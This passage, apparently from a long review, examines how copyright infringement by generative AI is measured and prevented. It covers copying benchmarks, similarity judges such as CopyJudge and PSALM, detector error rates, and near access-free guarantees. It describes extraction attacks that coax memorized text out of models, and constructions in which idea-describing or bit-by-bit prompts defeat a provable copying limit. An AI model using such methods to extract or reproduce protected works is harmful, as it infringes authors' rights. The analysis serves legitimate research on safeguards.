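| **Close paraphrase:** Nightly, Marta set the platform's timepiece four minutes slow so her perpetually tardy sibling could make the final service. He passed away in December, yet she carried on. When March arrived she finally left it correct, and someone unknown, carrying his old luggage, found the platform empty. | 2 | Probably infringes | Arguable |
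| **Plot summary:** A woman secretly slows a railway clock so her unpunctual brother never misses his train. She keeps doing it after he dies, and when she stops, a stranger carrying his suitcase arrives too late. | 2 | A jury could find it similar | Free |
| **Theme:** A grieving person keeps up an old habit, and giving it up hurts someone else. | 1 | Free | Free |

The unrelated sentence has by far the highest overlap with the story, though they share only an ordinary phrase. The paraphrase follows the story sentence by sentence but shares only the phrase "four minutes" with it. A filter strict enough to catch a two-word match would block almost everything written in English.

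Looser word matching would help with some paraphrases, and a program that compared meanings would do better. It should rank the paraphrase and the plot summary well above the unrelated sentence. But it would give the plot summary the same score in the last two columns, because the texts are identical. The program would also need information about whether Marta and her clock are real to distinguish those two cases.

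The paraphrase might infringe even if the original is a news report. Under *Nihon*, reporting the same facts with a different arrangement, sentence structure and phrasing does not infringe. This paraphrase changes the phrasing but keeps the order and most of the structure, so a publisher would have grounds to complain.

A developer could record whether each work in the reference set is fiction, then check fiction for copied characters and incidents and nonfiction mainly for copied wording and structure. This method would reach the same results as Stein's two rulings, but it would be less reliable for memoirs and magazine features, which present true events in a literary way. A single label for the whole *Top Gun* article, for example, would misclassify either the F-14's moving wings or the eagle.

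Blocking every summary of a novel would be a bad solution because it would deny students and reviewers short descriptions of theme or outline, which copyright allows, and many detailed summaries that may be fair use. Keeping summaries of fiction brief would lower the risk of infringement while restricting users less, though no court has said how brief they must be.

### Measuring copied plots

Most early tests of copying by language models looked for repeated text. *CopyBench* (Chen et al., 2024), a benchmark based on copyrighted fiction, tests for literal copying and for two kinds of non-literal copying, in which a model's story reuses a book's events or its characters.

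Chen and colleagues found non-literal copying even in fairly small models, and larger models copied more. Between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3, the rate of literal copying rose from 0.2 percent to 10.5 percent. The rate of non-literal copying started higher, at 2.3 percent, and more than doubled. Someone who checked only for matching text would therefore have found very little copying in the smaller model. The methods that Chen and colleagues tried for preventing copying during generation worked mainly on literal copying.

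These models are old now, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. The distinction between the two kinds of copying remains more useful. A 2026 review by Haviv and colleagues cites *CopyBench* as evidence that a model can keep a book's characters, relationships and fictional world without reusing its wording. The review discusses it alongside later work in which image models drew recognizable copyrighted characters from prompts that never named them.

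A count of shared events is not enough for a legal finding, because someone must first filter out the stock events. Haviv and colleagues recommend using benchmark results to decide where a model needs better safeguards, not whether it infringes.

### Is a memorized work a copy?

Researchers and lawyers also disagree about what follows when a model can repeat its training data. The scholars Cooper and Grimmelmann say a model has memorized a work if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. In their view, such a model "is a 'copy' of that training data" under copyright law. The Copyright Act supports them to some extent, because it defines a copy as an object from which a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", including with the help of a machine. A German court took a similar view in *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

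If the model is a copy, a filter that blocks every infringing output does not remove the problem, because the developer already has an unauthorized copy before anyone types a prompt. The developer would need a license or a defense such as fair use for the model as well.

Haviv and colleagues reply that a model may contain information about a work without being a copy of it. They compare an ordinary PDF, which standard software can open, with an encrypted one that nobody has the key to. Both files hold the same information, but the second is arguably not a copy because nobody can get the work out. They think the experiments that extract text from models are more like breaking into a file than opening it, because researchers use what they already know about the text they are looking for. In one study, researchers got passages of *The Great Gatsby* out of models by prompting them with other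 passages from the book.

The authors' expert in the OpenAI case worked in much the same way, and needed millions of prompts. The scholar who described the Snoopy problem argues in his October 2026 court brief, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, that courts considering fair use should look at outputs produced under realistic conditions. That would count against experiments like the expert's, but not against the summary of *A Game of Thrones*, since asking a chatbot to summarize a famous novel is an ordinary use.

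The encryption analogy seems to go too far when a model produces a long passage. A prompt can identify the page to continue from, but it does not contain the next 1,899 words, which have to come from the model. Haviv and colleagues accept that models hold such information and that a model could be a copy in some cases, so the disagreement is partly about how much effort retrieval can take before something no longer legally counts as a copy.

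They make a stronger argument about outputs, which is that memorization is neither sufficient nor necessary for infringement. It is not sufficient because models also memorize telephone numbers, book titles and idioms, which nobody owns. OpenAI admits in its brief that nothing in the initial training lets a model distinguish a common idiom from a passage that appears often because it comes from a popular copyrighted book.

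The *Cohere* case illustrates why copying does not require memorization. Command, Cohere's model, can search for articles and use them in its answers. The publishers say it reproduced their articles with this feature on, but often made up the text of articles users requested with it off. If they are right, Command copied articles it had not memorized, and a test for memorization would have missed the copying.

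### Four questions about an output

Haviv and colleagues propose that anyone evaluating an output for copyright purposes should ask four questions:

1. Is it substantially similar to protected expression?
2. Is the similarity literal or non-literal?
3. Does the similarity persist across different prompts?
4. Would similar outputs arise without access to the original work?

For the *Game of Thrones* summary, Stein has ruled only that a jury could answer yes to the first question. On the second question, the similarity is mostly non-literal, but that does not help OpenAI much because a novel with developed characters gets thick protection. If the work were a plain news report, mostly non-literal similarity would usually be enough to defeat the infringement claim.

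The third question helps a developer estimate how often a product will cause trouble, but it is not part of the legal test. One infringing output is enough for a claim, and Stein let the authors' case continue based on two outputs.

The fourth question comes closest to what lawyers mean by copying in fact. A model that had never encountered Martin's novels would not produce his characters and their particular fates, though it might well produce a story about rival noble families. To test this properly, a developer would have to train a second model without the novels and also without the reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles that retell them, because a model could learn the whole plot from those alone.

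## Using a model or metric to judge similarity

Only a court can decide whether an output is substantially similar to a protected work, but a developer may have to estimate the answer for millions of outputs. Researchers have built automated judges, which are programs that score this similarity. The simplest count shared words, and the most elaborate ask a language model to work through a court's steps. The meaning of a score depends largely on the labels that researchers checked the program against, because a program can agree closely with people who were answering a different question from the one a jury answers.

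### Counting shared words

*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) uses three common measures of overlap as a baseline. Exact match checks whether the whole source passage appears in the output. BLEU counts the runs of up to four words that the output shares with the source. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between, and compares its length with the lengths of the texts.

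The story about Marta begins "Every night Marta wound the station clock back four minutes". We can compare two other sentences with that clause.

| Sentence | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Nightly, Marta set the platform's timepiece four minutes slow | 0.42 |
| Marta reached the corner shop with four minutes to spare | 0.40 |

The first sentence is a paraphrase and the second is unrelated to clocks, but both contain "Marta", "the", "four" and "minutes" in the same order as the original. Exact match and basic BLEU give both sentences zero because neither shares three consecutive words with the original. Longer texts give these measures more words to compare.

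Embeddings do better with paraphrases. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text or picture so that items with similar content get similar lists. *Bridging the Copyright Gap* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, uses embeddings to compare translations, which may share almost no words with the original.

The benchmark treats a higher similarity score as a sign of greater infringement risk. But closeness in meaning does not show whether two texts share protected expression or only facts, as with the summary of Marta's story.

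### Measuring the distance between images

The crudest way to compare two images is to subtract one from the other pixel by pixel. Moving a figure slightly to the left can change the result a lot, even though a viewer would hardly notice. LPIPS compares features that a neural network extracts from each image, which matches human perception more closely. SSCD is a neural network trained to recognize altered copies of an image. PDF-Emb was trained on 36,000 examples to measure how closely a generated image copies a real one.

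*CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with its own system, which uses vision-language models (language models that can also examine images). The main test used 4,000 pairs from D-Rep, a dataset in which people scored the similarity of real and generated images from 0 to 5, and the researchers counted a score of 4 or 5 as infringement. They also generated pictures of ten cartoon characters and ten artworks with three image models, and picked 60 infringing and 60 non-infringing examples by hand.

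The table shows the percentage of cases that each method classified correctly. The last row is a program that never finds infringement.

| Method | D-Rep | Cartoon characters | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 27.4 | 51.7 | 50.0 |
| LPIPS | 26.9 | 56.7 | 66.7 |
| SSCD | 43.7 | 58.3 | 90.0 |
| PDF-Emb | 79.9 | 61.7 | 81.7 |
| CopyJudge | 75.7 | 91.7 | 93.3 |
| Never infringing | about 73 | 50 | 50 |

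SSCD does well on artworks but badly on characters. We would expect this from the Snoopy problem, because a new picture of a character need not be an altered copy of an earlier one.

Liu and colleagues obtained the low scores on D-Rep after setting each method's cutoff to maximize its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged pairs that are infringing) and recall (the share of infringing pairs that are flagged). For pixel distance and LPIPS, the best cutoff flagged nearly every pair, although only about 27 percent of the pairs counted as infringing. If the researchers chose the cutoffs using the test pairs, the scores also somewhat overstate every method's performance.

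### How CopyJudge reaches a score

CopyJudge follows the three steps of *Altai*, the Second Circuit's software case. First, a vision-language model describes the composition, themes, colors, textures and unusual features of both images. A second model then removes whatever it classifies as unprotectable, such as generic concepts, common patterns and public-domain material.

Three copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then compare what is left. Each gives a similarity score between 0 and 1, a confidence level and a reason. Each reads the others' answers and may change its own. The exchange ends when the scores are close, or after five rounds. Another model, the meta-judge, reads the results and sets the final score. The system finds infringement if that score is above a cutoff. To bring the scores closer to human judgments, the researchers also show the models 18 examples from D-Rep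 with their human scores.

The published figures imply that CopyJudge raised no false alarms on the hand-picked images and missed nine of the 60 infringing ones. This is a good result, though the researchers who picked the images may have avoided borderline cases. CopyJudge did much worse on D-Rep, where it was only about three percentage points more accurate than a program that never finds infringement. Its scores there imply that it caught a little under half of the infringing pairs.

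Liu and colleagues also tested the parts of the system separately on 200 D-Rep pairs.

| Version | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 73.7 | 42.4 |
| With abstraction and filtration | 76.5 | 44.8 |
| With debate | 75.0 | 43.5 |
| With scored examples | 76.5 | 48.4 |
| With all three | 78.5 | 51.7 |

The scored examples raised CopyJudge's F1 on D-Rep more than the legal steps did. This is unsurprising because the test measures agreement with people who scored similarity, and the examples show the models how those people score. As far as Liu and colleagues describe the dataset, nobody asked its annotators to disregard unprotected elements. A model that correctly ignored a stock pose would therefore score lower whenever the annotators had counted it. D-Rep cannot show whether CopyJudge filters out unprotected elements well, and to some extent it penalizes doing so.

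The system also departs from *Altai* in important ways. It filters both images, while the Second Circuit said to filter the plaintiff's work. The three models still receive the complete pictures for comparison, so the unprotected elements can influence their scores. The system also relies on a single instruction for a model to identify which elements are "likely unprotectable under copyright law", with no record of earlier works to check the answer against. Liu and colleagues did not test these answers separately.

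The three copies of the model in the debate share the same training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes about what is generic. Their agreement is therefore probably weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts.

### Regenerating until the judge approves

CopyJudge can also work during generation. If a picture scores above the cutoff, another model uses the score and the reasons for it to rewrite the prompt, keeping as much of the original request as possible. The image generator then generates a new picture, and the loop continues until the score is low enough. A developer who controls the generator can also search for different starting noise, which changes the picture without changing the prompt.

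Liu and colleagues tested prompt rewriting on 200 images that an older version of Stable Diffusion had memorized, and the average infringement score fell from 0.87 to 0.47. When prompts asked for cartoon characters by name, the average fell from 0.81 to 0.45 with rewriting alone and to 0.35 when the researchers also changed the noise. When prompts for OpenAI's DALL·E 3 described the characters without naming them, the average fell from 0.78 to 0.55. The new pictures matched the original prompts slightly less well.

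CopyJudge produced all of these infringement scores itself, so they show that the loop satisfies CopyJudge, not that the new pictures are lawful. Each retry also gives CopyJudge another chance to pass an infringing picture, and it missed nine of 60 (15 percent) in the earlier test. If a prompt kept producing infringing pictures and CopyJudge's mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would wrongly pass would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 percent. Real mistakes are not independent, and rewriting the prompt should make later pictures less similar, so the true figure may be much lower. Measuring it would require people, or at least a different judge, to score the pictures that the loop accepts.

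### Questions from European law

PSALM, Scharrenberg and Sun's system for judging text, breaks similarity into dimensions that they derived from EU copyright law and the academic study of narrative. Six of its ten evaluators measure similarity.

| Dimension | Gets the most weight | Gets the least weight |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Vocabulary and sentence structure | Tone |
| Narrative voice | Point of view and distance from the characters | Addresses to the reader |
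| Character | Traits, development and relationships | Role, such as mentor |
| Plot | Sequence of events and overall structure | General plot functions |
| Scene sequence | Content and internal structure of scenes | Standard scene types |
| World building | Geography and rules, such as a system of magic | General logic of the world |

Three of the other four evaluators cover parody, pastiche and quotation, which EU law allows under certain conditions. The fourth covers scènes à faire and measures how much of the similarity consists of stock elements.

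For each dimension, a language model compares the two texts on several narrower points and rates each on a five-band scale from clearly different to nearly identical. The model then uses these ratings, with instructions on how to weight them, to assign an overall score of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. The researchers set the weights by judgment rather than fitting them to decided cases.

The weights make PSALM more useful than a single similarity score. A shared chain of events counts for much more than a shared mentor, which is roughly what Hand's levels of generality require. A developer can also see which dimension produced a high score, and a lawyer who disagrees with the weights can change them.

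Some of PSALM's dimensions fit the law poorly, though. Copyright generally does not protect style, but a new story in a famous novelist's manner could score highly on writing style without taking any particular passage, character or plot. A general score for style or voice also does not identify the recognizable creative elements that *Mio and konektra* requires. PSALM scores stock elements separately and does not subtract them from the other scores.

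To test PSALM, Scharrenberg and Sun wrote 50 pairs of texts, five for each evaluator, and gave each pair an intended score. They ran each pair five times with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. Every evaluator came within 0.1 of the intended score at least 92 percent of the time. The largest errors were on characters and pastiche, where the researchers expect human experts to disagree too.

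This shows that the model applies the instructions consistently to clear examples. The same people wrote the instructions, the examples and the answers, so the results do not show that a court would agree. Scharrenberg and Sun describe the results as evidence of "measurement stability, not of legal validity" and call for benchmarks labeled by legal experts.

Their main experiment shows why a developer might still want such a judge alongside word matching. They trained a small Llama model on translated passages of Dutch literature from before 1900, then used unlearning to make it stop reproducing some of them. Exact matches with those passages fell to zero, but the scores for style and voice fell only to about 0.25–0.35. The researchers conclude that some imitation remains after literal copying stops. The effect looks modest, because the English model averaged 0.18 on these dimensions before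 they trained it on the passages.

### Comparing bodies of work

Everything described so far compares one output with one earlier work. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that this is a poor way to study a generative model, which can produce an effectively unlimited number of outputs. Their test compares a sample of works from each of two sources, such as a model and a group of human artists, to determine whether the samples differ by more than chance would explain.

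The test turns each work into an embedding and calculates how similar every pair of works is. It then combines three averages into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

Suppose the model's pictures have an average similarity of 0.8 to one another, the artists' pictures have an average similarity of 0.7 to one another, and the average similarity between the model's pictures and the artists' is 0.6. The result is 0.8 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.3. If both samples came from the same source, the three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero.

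To find out whether 0.3 is large, the test pools all the pictures, then repeatedly splits them at random into two new groups and redoes the calculation. If random groups almost never reach 0.3, the sources probably differ. Mukherjee and Chang tried this on handwritten digits, patent abstracts and art. The test often detected a difference with only five to ten images or seven to 20 texts from each source. It could tell AI-generated art from human art in a dataset where people were only about 58 percent accurate.

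The researchers take this as evidence that image models mostly don't reproduce their training data. The test supports only the narrower conclusion that the two sets of pictures differ consistently. A model that copied every picture and gave each copy the same glossy finish could also pass as distinct.

For infringement, the greater problem is that averages hide rare events. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that a model which copies only occasionally can still look clearly distinct from its training data, so they recommend a separate search for individual copies. The test could show whether a model's pictures as a group resemble one painter's work, but that is mostly a question of style. A developer could use the test to monitor a model over time, but not to decide whether to release a particular picture.

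### How well detectors recognize characters

A filter often has to detect that a picture shows a protected character without a particular earlier work to compare it with. Researchers have tested whether vision-language models can do this.

In *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 200 generated images for each of five characters: Iron Man, Batman, Spider-Man, Superman and Super Mario. Some showed the character, and others were near misses, such as a different hero with a cape. For 50 images that were hard to classify, ten people familiar with the characters voted on whether the figure resembled the target character.

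Seven models caught most of the real characters but also flagged many of the near misses. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) summarize the results in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* as recall above 0.8 and precision below 0.6, with exceptions, especially for Mario, where precision reached 0.82.

High recall doesn't necessarily mean that a model judges similarity well. Without examples to guide it, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 identified every real character, but its precision ranged from 0.42 for Spider-Man to 0.64 for Mario. Those figures are almost exactly the shares of real characters in the image sets, so a program that flagged every image would have scored about the same.

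Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to explain some of its false alarms. Its explanations cited a hat, mustache and overalls for Mario, and a web-slinging pose for Spider-Man. The researchers conclude that the models detect individual features but fail to judge the figure as a whole, which is similar to Hand's complaint about the playwright's list of emotions. The explanations are weak evidence for this, because the researchers asked for "a plausible reason" to call each image a violation, and a model can produce one regardless of what led to its original answer. Some of the labels are also debatable, since a court might well find that a figure with Mario's hat, mustache, overalls and gloves infringes, even if most of the ten voters thought it looked like someone else.

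These models are now old. Hoag and colleagues, most of whom work at Sony AI, tested 14 newer open models on 14,809 images related to 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. Human reviewers had checked every image and found that 6,885 showed the intended subject. The best detector, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, had an F1 score of 71.3 percent and an accuracy of 67.7 percent, ahead of a much larger model from the same family. Flagging every image would have given an F1 score of about 63 percent, so the improvement is fairly small.

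### What happens when copying is rare

These scores and the numbers of positive and negative images determine the detector's error rates. The detector caught about 86 percent of the images that showed the intended subject and wrongly flagged about 48 percent of those that did not. About 61 percent of its flags were correct.

That last figure depends on how common protected characters are. They appeared in nearly half of the test images, but probably appear in far fewer of the pictures that ordinary users request. If *p* is the share of outputs that show a protected character, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then:

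share of flags that are correct = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The table applies the formula to 1,000 outputs.

| Outputs with a protected character | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.5% (as in the test) | 401 | 64 | 259 | 61% |
| 5% | 43 | 7 | 460 | 9% |
| 1% | 9 | 1 | 480 | 2% |

If 5 percent of outputs showed protected characters, a filter that blocked every flagged picture would block about half of all outputs, and more than 90 percent of the blocked pictures would be mistakes. It would still release seven pictures of protected characters per 1,000 outputs. For even half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 48 percent to about 4.5 percent.

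The false alarm rate may be lower in practice, because the negative images came from searches and prompts that named a character, celebrity or brand, and many were probably near misses. A detector should raise fewer false alarms on pictures of mountains or kitchens.

Some of the "false alarms" may also have been correct. The reviewers recorded whether an image showed the intended subject, but the detector was instructed to look for any recognizable character, celebrity or logo. If a search for one superhero returned a picture of another, the detector could correctly recognize the second hero and its answer would still count as a false alarm. If half of the false alarms were of this kind, the corrected false-alarm rate would be about 32 percent, and the detector would still wrongly flag around 300 of the 950 harmless outputs in the example.

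The detector is therefore too inaccurate to block pictures by itself, but it could be used to select pictures for a slower check against reference images. Its errors also affect research, because Hoag and colleagues used it to measure how often commercial image generators produce protected material.

### What the labels recorded

None of these tests used a court's finding as the right answer.

| Test | What counted as the right answer |
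|---|---|
| CopyJudge on D-Rep | People's scores for overall similarity |
| CopyJudge on characters and artworks | The researchers' own choice of infringing images |
| PSALM | The similarity that the researchers intended when they wrote each pair |
| Distributional test | Which source the works came from |
| Xu and colleagues | Whether people thought a figure resembled a character |
| Hoag and colleagues | Whether people recognized the intended subject |

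Recognition is the easiest of these to label but the furthest from infringement. A viewer can recognize the 1928 Mickey Mouse, who is free to use, as easily as the protected version from *Fantasia*. A celebrity's face raises questions about publicity rights, and a logo mainly about trademarks. Hoag and colleagues say their results are not an assessment of legal risk.

Overall similarity scores are more useful because they may approximate an ordinary observer's impressions. But to support a program that follows the extrinsic test, the annotators would need to know which elements to disregard. Lawyers or experts in the relevant art could mark those elements first, and lay people could then judge what remains.

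### Testing a judge against decided cases

Music researchers have come closest to using real verdicts. In *Perceptual vs. automated judgements of music copyright infringement*, Yuan, Oishi and colleagues (2020) gave 20 participants the disputed parts of songs from 17 decided cases, as full audio, melody alone or lyrics alone. Fourteen of the decisions came from the United States and three from Japan, according to Copyright Evidence's *Yuan et al. (2020)*. Yuan, Cronin and colleagues (2023) followed with a larger study of 51 participants and 40 cases, *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases*. Both studies compared listeners' judgments with the results of similarity algorithms.

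This is a much better design for legal purposes than asking whether people recognize a character. But the researchers included only cases in which the similarity of original expression played a major part in the decision. As Musicologize's *Are computers really better at judging copyright infringement cases than humans?* points out, they left out disputes in which the songs were alike because both resembled public-domain works. This makes the comparison cleaner but removes the cases that would test filtration. A program that only measured how alike two songs sound could do well on the remaining cases and still fail on a pair that shared a folk tune.

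A valid test for a generation-time system would have to restore those cases. It should include works like the *Top Gun* article and film, and check the program's output for each element that the court discussed. It would also need both cases won by plaintiffs and cases won by defendants. A program that always returned "no infringement" would have scored 100 percent on the six cases that Scheffler and colleagues used.

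Researchers should label each case by the court's answer on similarity, not by who won, because fair use or independent creation can decide a case. They should also separate final findings from rulings that a jury could find similarity, such as Judge Stein's on the summary of *A Game of Thrones*. For each case, they should record which court's test applied.

Language models are also difficult to test because their training data may include the decisions. A model that correctly judges the Miles Davis tattoo might be repeating the verdict from news reports it was trained on. Researchers could use cases decided after the model's training ended, or replace famous works with disguised versions that raise the same legal question. They would also have to set the program's similarity cutoff before looking at the test cases.

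The final obstacle is the shortage of usable test cases. If a program got 30 of 40 cases right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 86 percent. Narrowing the margin of error to five percentage points would take nearly 300 cases, all with surviving copies of both works and a clear finding on similarity. For novels, films and pictures, someone would have to assemble most of that collection from court files. It would contain disputes that people thought worth litigating, which are probably closer calls than most of what a filter checks. To estimate how often the program would wrongly block a user, researchers would need a second set, made up of ordinary outputs labeled by lawyers.

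## Proving that a model does not copy

Some computer scientists have tried to avoid judging similarity by starting from the rule that independent creation does not infringe, however alike two works are. If a developer could prove that a model behaves almost as though it had never seen a novel, the model's outputs should rarely resemble the novel, whichever test of resemblance a court applies. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this idea into a mathematical condition called near access-freeness (NAF).

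### Staying close to a model that never saw the work

Vyas and colleagues define a safe model for each protected work as one trained on data that excludes that work. Given a prompt, the real model and the safe model each assign a probability to every possible output. The real model is near access-free if, for every protected work, its probabilities stay within *k* bits of the safe model's. The value of *k* may vary by prompt, though a stricter version of the definition sets one limit for all prompts.

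There are several ways to measure the distance between the two models. Under the strictest, the condition applies to every single output:

probability from the real model ≤ 2ᵏ × probability from the safe model

If *k* is 0, no output can be more likely than it would be from the safe model, and if *k* is 3, an output can be up to eight times as likely.

The same limit holds for any group of outputs, because we can add up their probabilities under each model. The group could be all the outputs that a court would find substantially similar to the novel. The limit applies even though nobody can list these outputs, so using the definition doesn't require anyone to judge similarity. If the safe model has a one in a billion chance of producing an output from this group, a model with a *k* of 3 has at most an eight in a billion chance.

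Vyas and colleagues expect the safe model's chance of copying a passage to shrink exponentially with the passage's length. The exception is when the prompt already contains the work. If a user pastes in a chapter and asks for it back, the safe model will probably return it, so the definition allows the real model to return it too. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting a text into a word processor, where nobody would blame the software for the copy.

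### Combining two models

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would take far too much computation. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in half and train one model on each half. If a work appears only once in the data, one model was trained without it and can serve as the safe model for that work. To combine the models, they take the lower of the two probabilities for each possible output, then scale the results up so that they add up to 1.

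Suppose a novel is in the first half of the data, and a prompt has only three possible outputs: a copied passage and two harmless ones, A and B.

| Output | Model 1, which saw the novel | Model 2, which did not | Lower of the two | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00025 |
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.49988 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4999 | 0.2 | 0.49988 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.4001 | 1 |

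Dividing by 0.4001 multiplies each of the lower probabilities by about 2.5. No output can therefore be more than about 2.5 times as likely as under either model, and *k* is log₂ 2.5, or about 1.32. The chance of the copy falls from 60 percent in Model 1 to 0.025 percent in the combined model. Model 1 protects a work in the second half of the data in the same way.

The sum of the lower probabilities measures how much the two models agree. If they agreed completely, the sum would be 1 and *k* would be 0. If they had no outputs in common, the sum would be 0 and the combined model could not produce anything.

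Vyas and colleagues tested the method on small language models. The combined model predicted text slightly better than the two it came from, perhaps because it averaged out some of their errors. For the larger pair, with 350 million parameters each, the average *k* per token was only about 7 percent of the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is. If that ratio held everywhere, the chance of copying a passage would fall exponentially with its length. But the 7 percent figure is an average over ordinary text, and the two models' predictions probably differ most on passages that only one of them has memorized. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind their calculation will not strictly hold.

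### Setting a limit on information

A second method lets the developer choose the limit. It draws an output from a model trained on all the data. If that model is more than 2ᵏ times as likely to produce the output as either safe model is, the method rejects the output and draws another.

Vyas and colleagues tested this on a standard collection of 50,000 tiny pictures, adding many copies of two other pictures to stand in for copyrighted works. The ordinary model reproduced both. With *k* set to 500, the method rejected 3.5 percent of outputs, and none of the 2,000 pictures they sampled from it was a copy.

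The researchers put the chance of producing one particular picture by accident at roughly 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so even a limit of 2⁵⁰⁰ times that chance is tiny, about 2⁻⁷¹⁸⁰. However, the calculation covers only exact reproduction. A picture can infringe without matching every pixel, and the chance of producing any of the many close matches would be higher.

The limit can also allow a short copied output but reject a long one. Suppose a seven-digit telephone number appears in only one directory in the training data. A model that had not seen the directory would have a one in ten million chance of guessing the number, which corresponds to about 23 bits. With *k* set to 30, the method would allow the number. At Shannon's estimate of 12 bits per word, a copied passage of 100 words contains about 1,200 bits, so the method would reject it.

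Limiting the amount of information a model can leak fits copyright law well for short facts and phrases. Vyas and colleagues argue that a leak of a few bits is unlikely to infringe, although it could be a serious breach of privacy. But a long list of facts or a detailed account of a new technique also contains a lot of information, so the method would tend to reject those as well, although copyright leaves them free. In the example with three outputs, the "copy" could equally be the correct answer to a question about a discovery that only one article reported, and the numbers would be the same.

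### When both halves contain the work

The two-model method depends on keeping each work out of one half of the data. Suppose the novel is in both halves, and Model 2 now gives the copy a probability of 0.5, A 0.3 and B 0.2. The lower probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 0.9. After scaling, the combined model produces the copy 56 percent of the time. Yet *k* has fallen to 0.15 because the two models' probabilities are closer, so a developer who monitored only *k* would think the protection had improved.

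Vyas and colleagues offer a remedy for works that appear a few times. If no work appears in more than *m* items, the developer can split the data into *m* + 1 parts and train a model on each. Any given work will then be missing from at least one part. The developer would need three models for a photograph that appears on two websites. Snoopy may appear in thousands of pictures, so the developer would need thousands of models, each trained on a small fraction of the data.

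The developer could instead put every picture of Snoopy in the same half, perhaps by grouping the data by content or author, but someone would have to find them all, including fan art and photographs of toys. The researchers treat a protected work as roughly the size of one output, such as a single artwork. They reason that a model may lawfully learn from all of an artist's work if it copies no single piece. That is true of style but not of characters like Snoopy.

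*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) gives another example of expression that remains in the training data after the original is removed. Andy Warhol based 16 portraits of the singer Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits could reproduce Goldsmith's protected expression without being trained on her photograph. This could infringe her copyright even if Warhol's portraits were lawful, so excluding the photograph from the training data would not make the model safe.

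Larger datasets make the problem worse. According to *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026), a generator with a rich enough body of works can produce any output in several ways, so no single work is essential. Removing one work at a time would then change very little, even if many of the remaining works borrowed from the one removed.

### Using a safe model trained on licensed text

A single safe model could serve for all protected works if it were trained on none of them. In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) trained a small model only on public-domain and openly licensed text. They used it to constrain the output of Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 70B, which writes better but sometimes reproduces text from novels.

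The method blends the two models' probabilities for each token. It stays as close to Llama as it can within a budget that limits divergence from the safe model. Tokens on which the models agree use almost none of this budget, and the method saves what is left for later tokens. If the prompt looks like text that Llama has memorized, the method starts with a smaller budget, because copying tends to begin early in an output.

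He and colleagues tested this on passages from 16 copyrighted novels. They measured how much more Llama copied than the safe model did, and looked for settings of the blended model that removed at least 75 percent of that difference. With the best of these settings, the blended model scored 4.0 out of 5 for fluency, while the safe model alone scored 3.0. In a separate test on biographies, evidence supported 53 percent of the blended model's factual claims but only 9 percent of the safe model's. The blended model ran about 1.1 times slower than Llama alone.

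This is good evidence that a model can copy much less text and still state many facts. However, all six measures of copying count shared words or characters of text, so the 75 percent figure does not cover copied plots.

The guarantee is also weaker than the limit on every output described earlier, because the main version of the method limits only the average divergence. A model that recites a 1,200-bit passage once in every 100 attempts, and otherwise behaves exactly like the safe model, has an average divergence of only about 12 bits, but its divergence under the strictest measure is more than 1,190 bits. In the researchers' tests, a version that uses the strictest measure gave a better balance between copying and fluency, but a worse balance between copying and factual accuracy.

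He and colleagues warn that their guarantee does not certify that an output is lawful, and that what it means in practice depends on whether the safe model is free of copyrighted material. Using only openly licensed text may not ensure this, since an openly licensed encyclopedia article can retell a novel's plot in detail.

### Two ways around the guarantee

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves in two ways that a near access-free model can copy word for word, even if every work appears only once in the data.

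The first uses a prompt that describes a work's ideas. In the earlier example, only Model 1 has seen the novel. If a description of the novel's ideas makes Model 1 certain to return the copy, its probabilities become 1, 0 and 0, while Model 2's are still 0.0001, 0.5 and 0.4999. The copy is then the only output that has a nonzero probability under both models, so after scaling the combined model returns it every time. For this prompt, *k* rises to about 13.3. The guarantee still holds, but it limits the chance of copying to 2¹³·³ × 0.0001, which is 100 percent.

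To prove this for datasets in general, Cohen designs a training method that adds a lookup table to an ordinary model and indexes each work by its ideas. A request for rhyming advice about facing life's fears and taking charge of one's actions contains nothing that copyright protects, but the model might respond with the whole of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

The second way around the guarantee uses many prompts, and it works even if the same low limit on *k* applies to each one. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a coin flip, so it copies nothing. The real model answers prompt 1 with the first bit of its training data, prompt 2 with the second bit, and so on. It gives each correct bit with probability 1, compared with ½ for the safe model, so *k* is only 1. At eight bits per character, a user could recover a page of 2,000 characters with 16,000 prompts.

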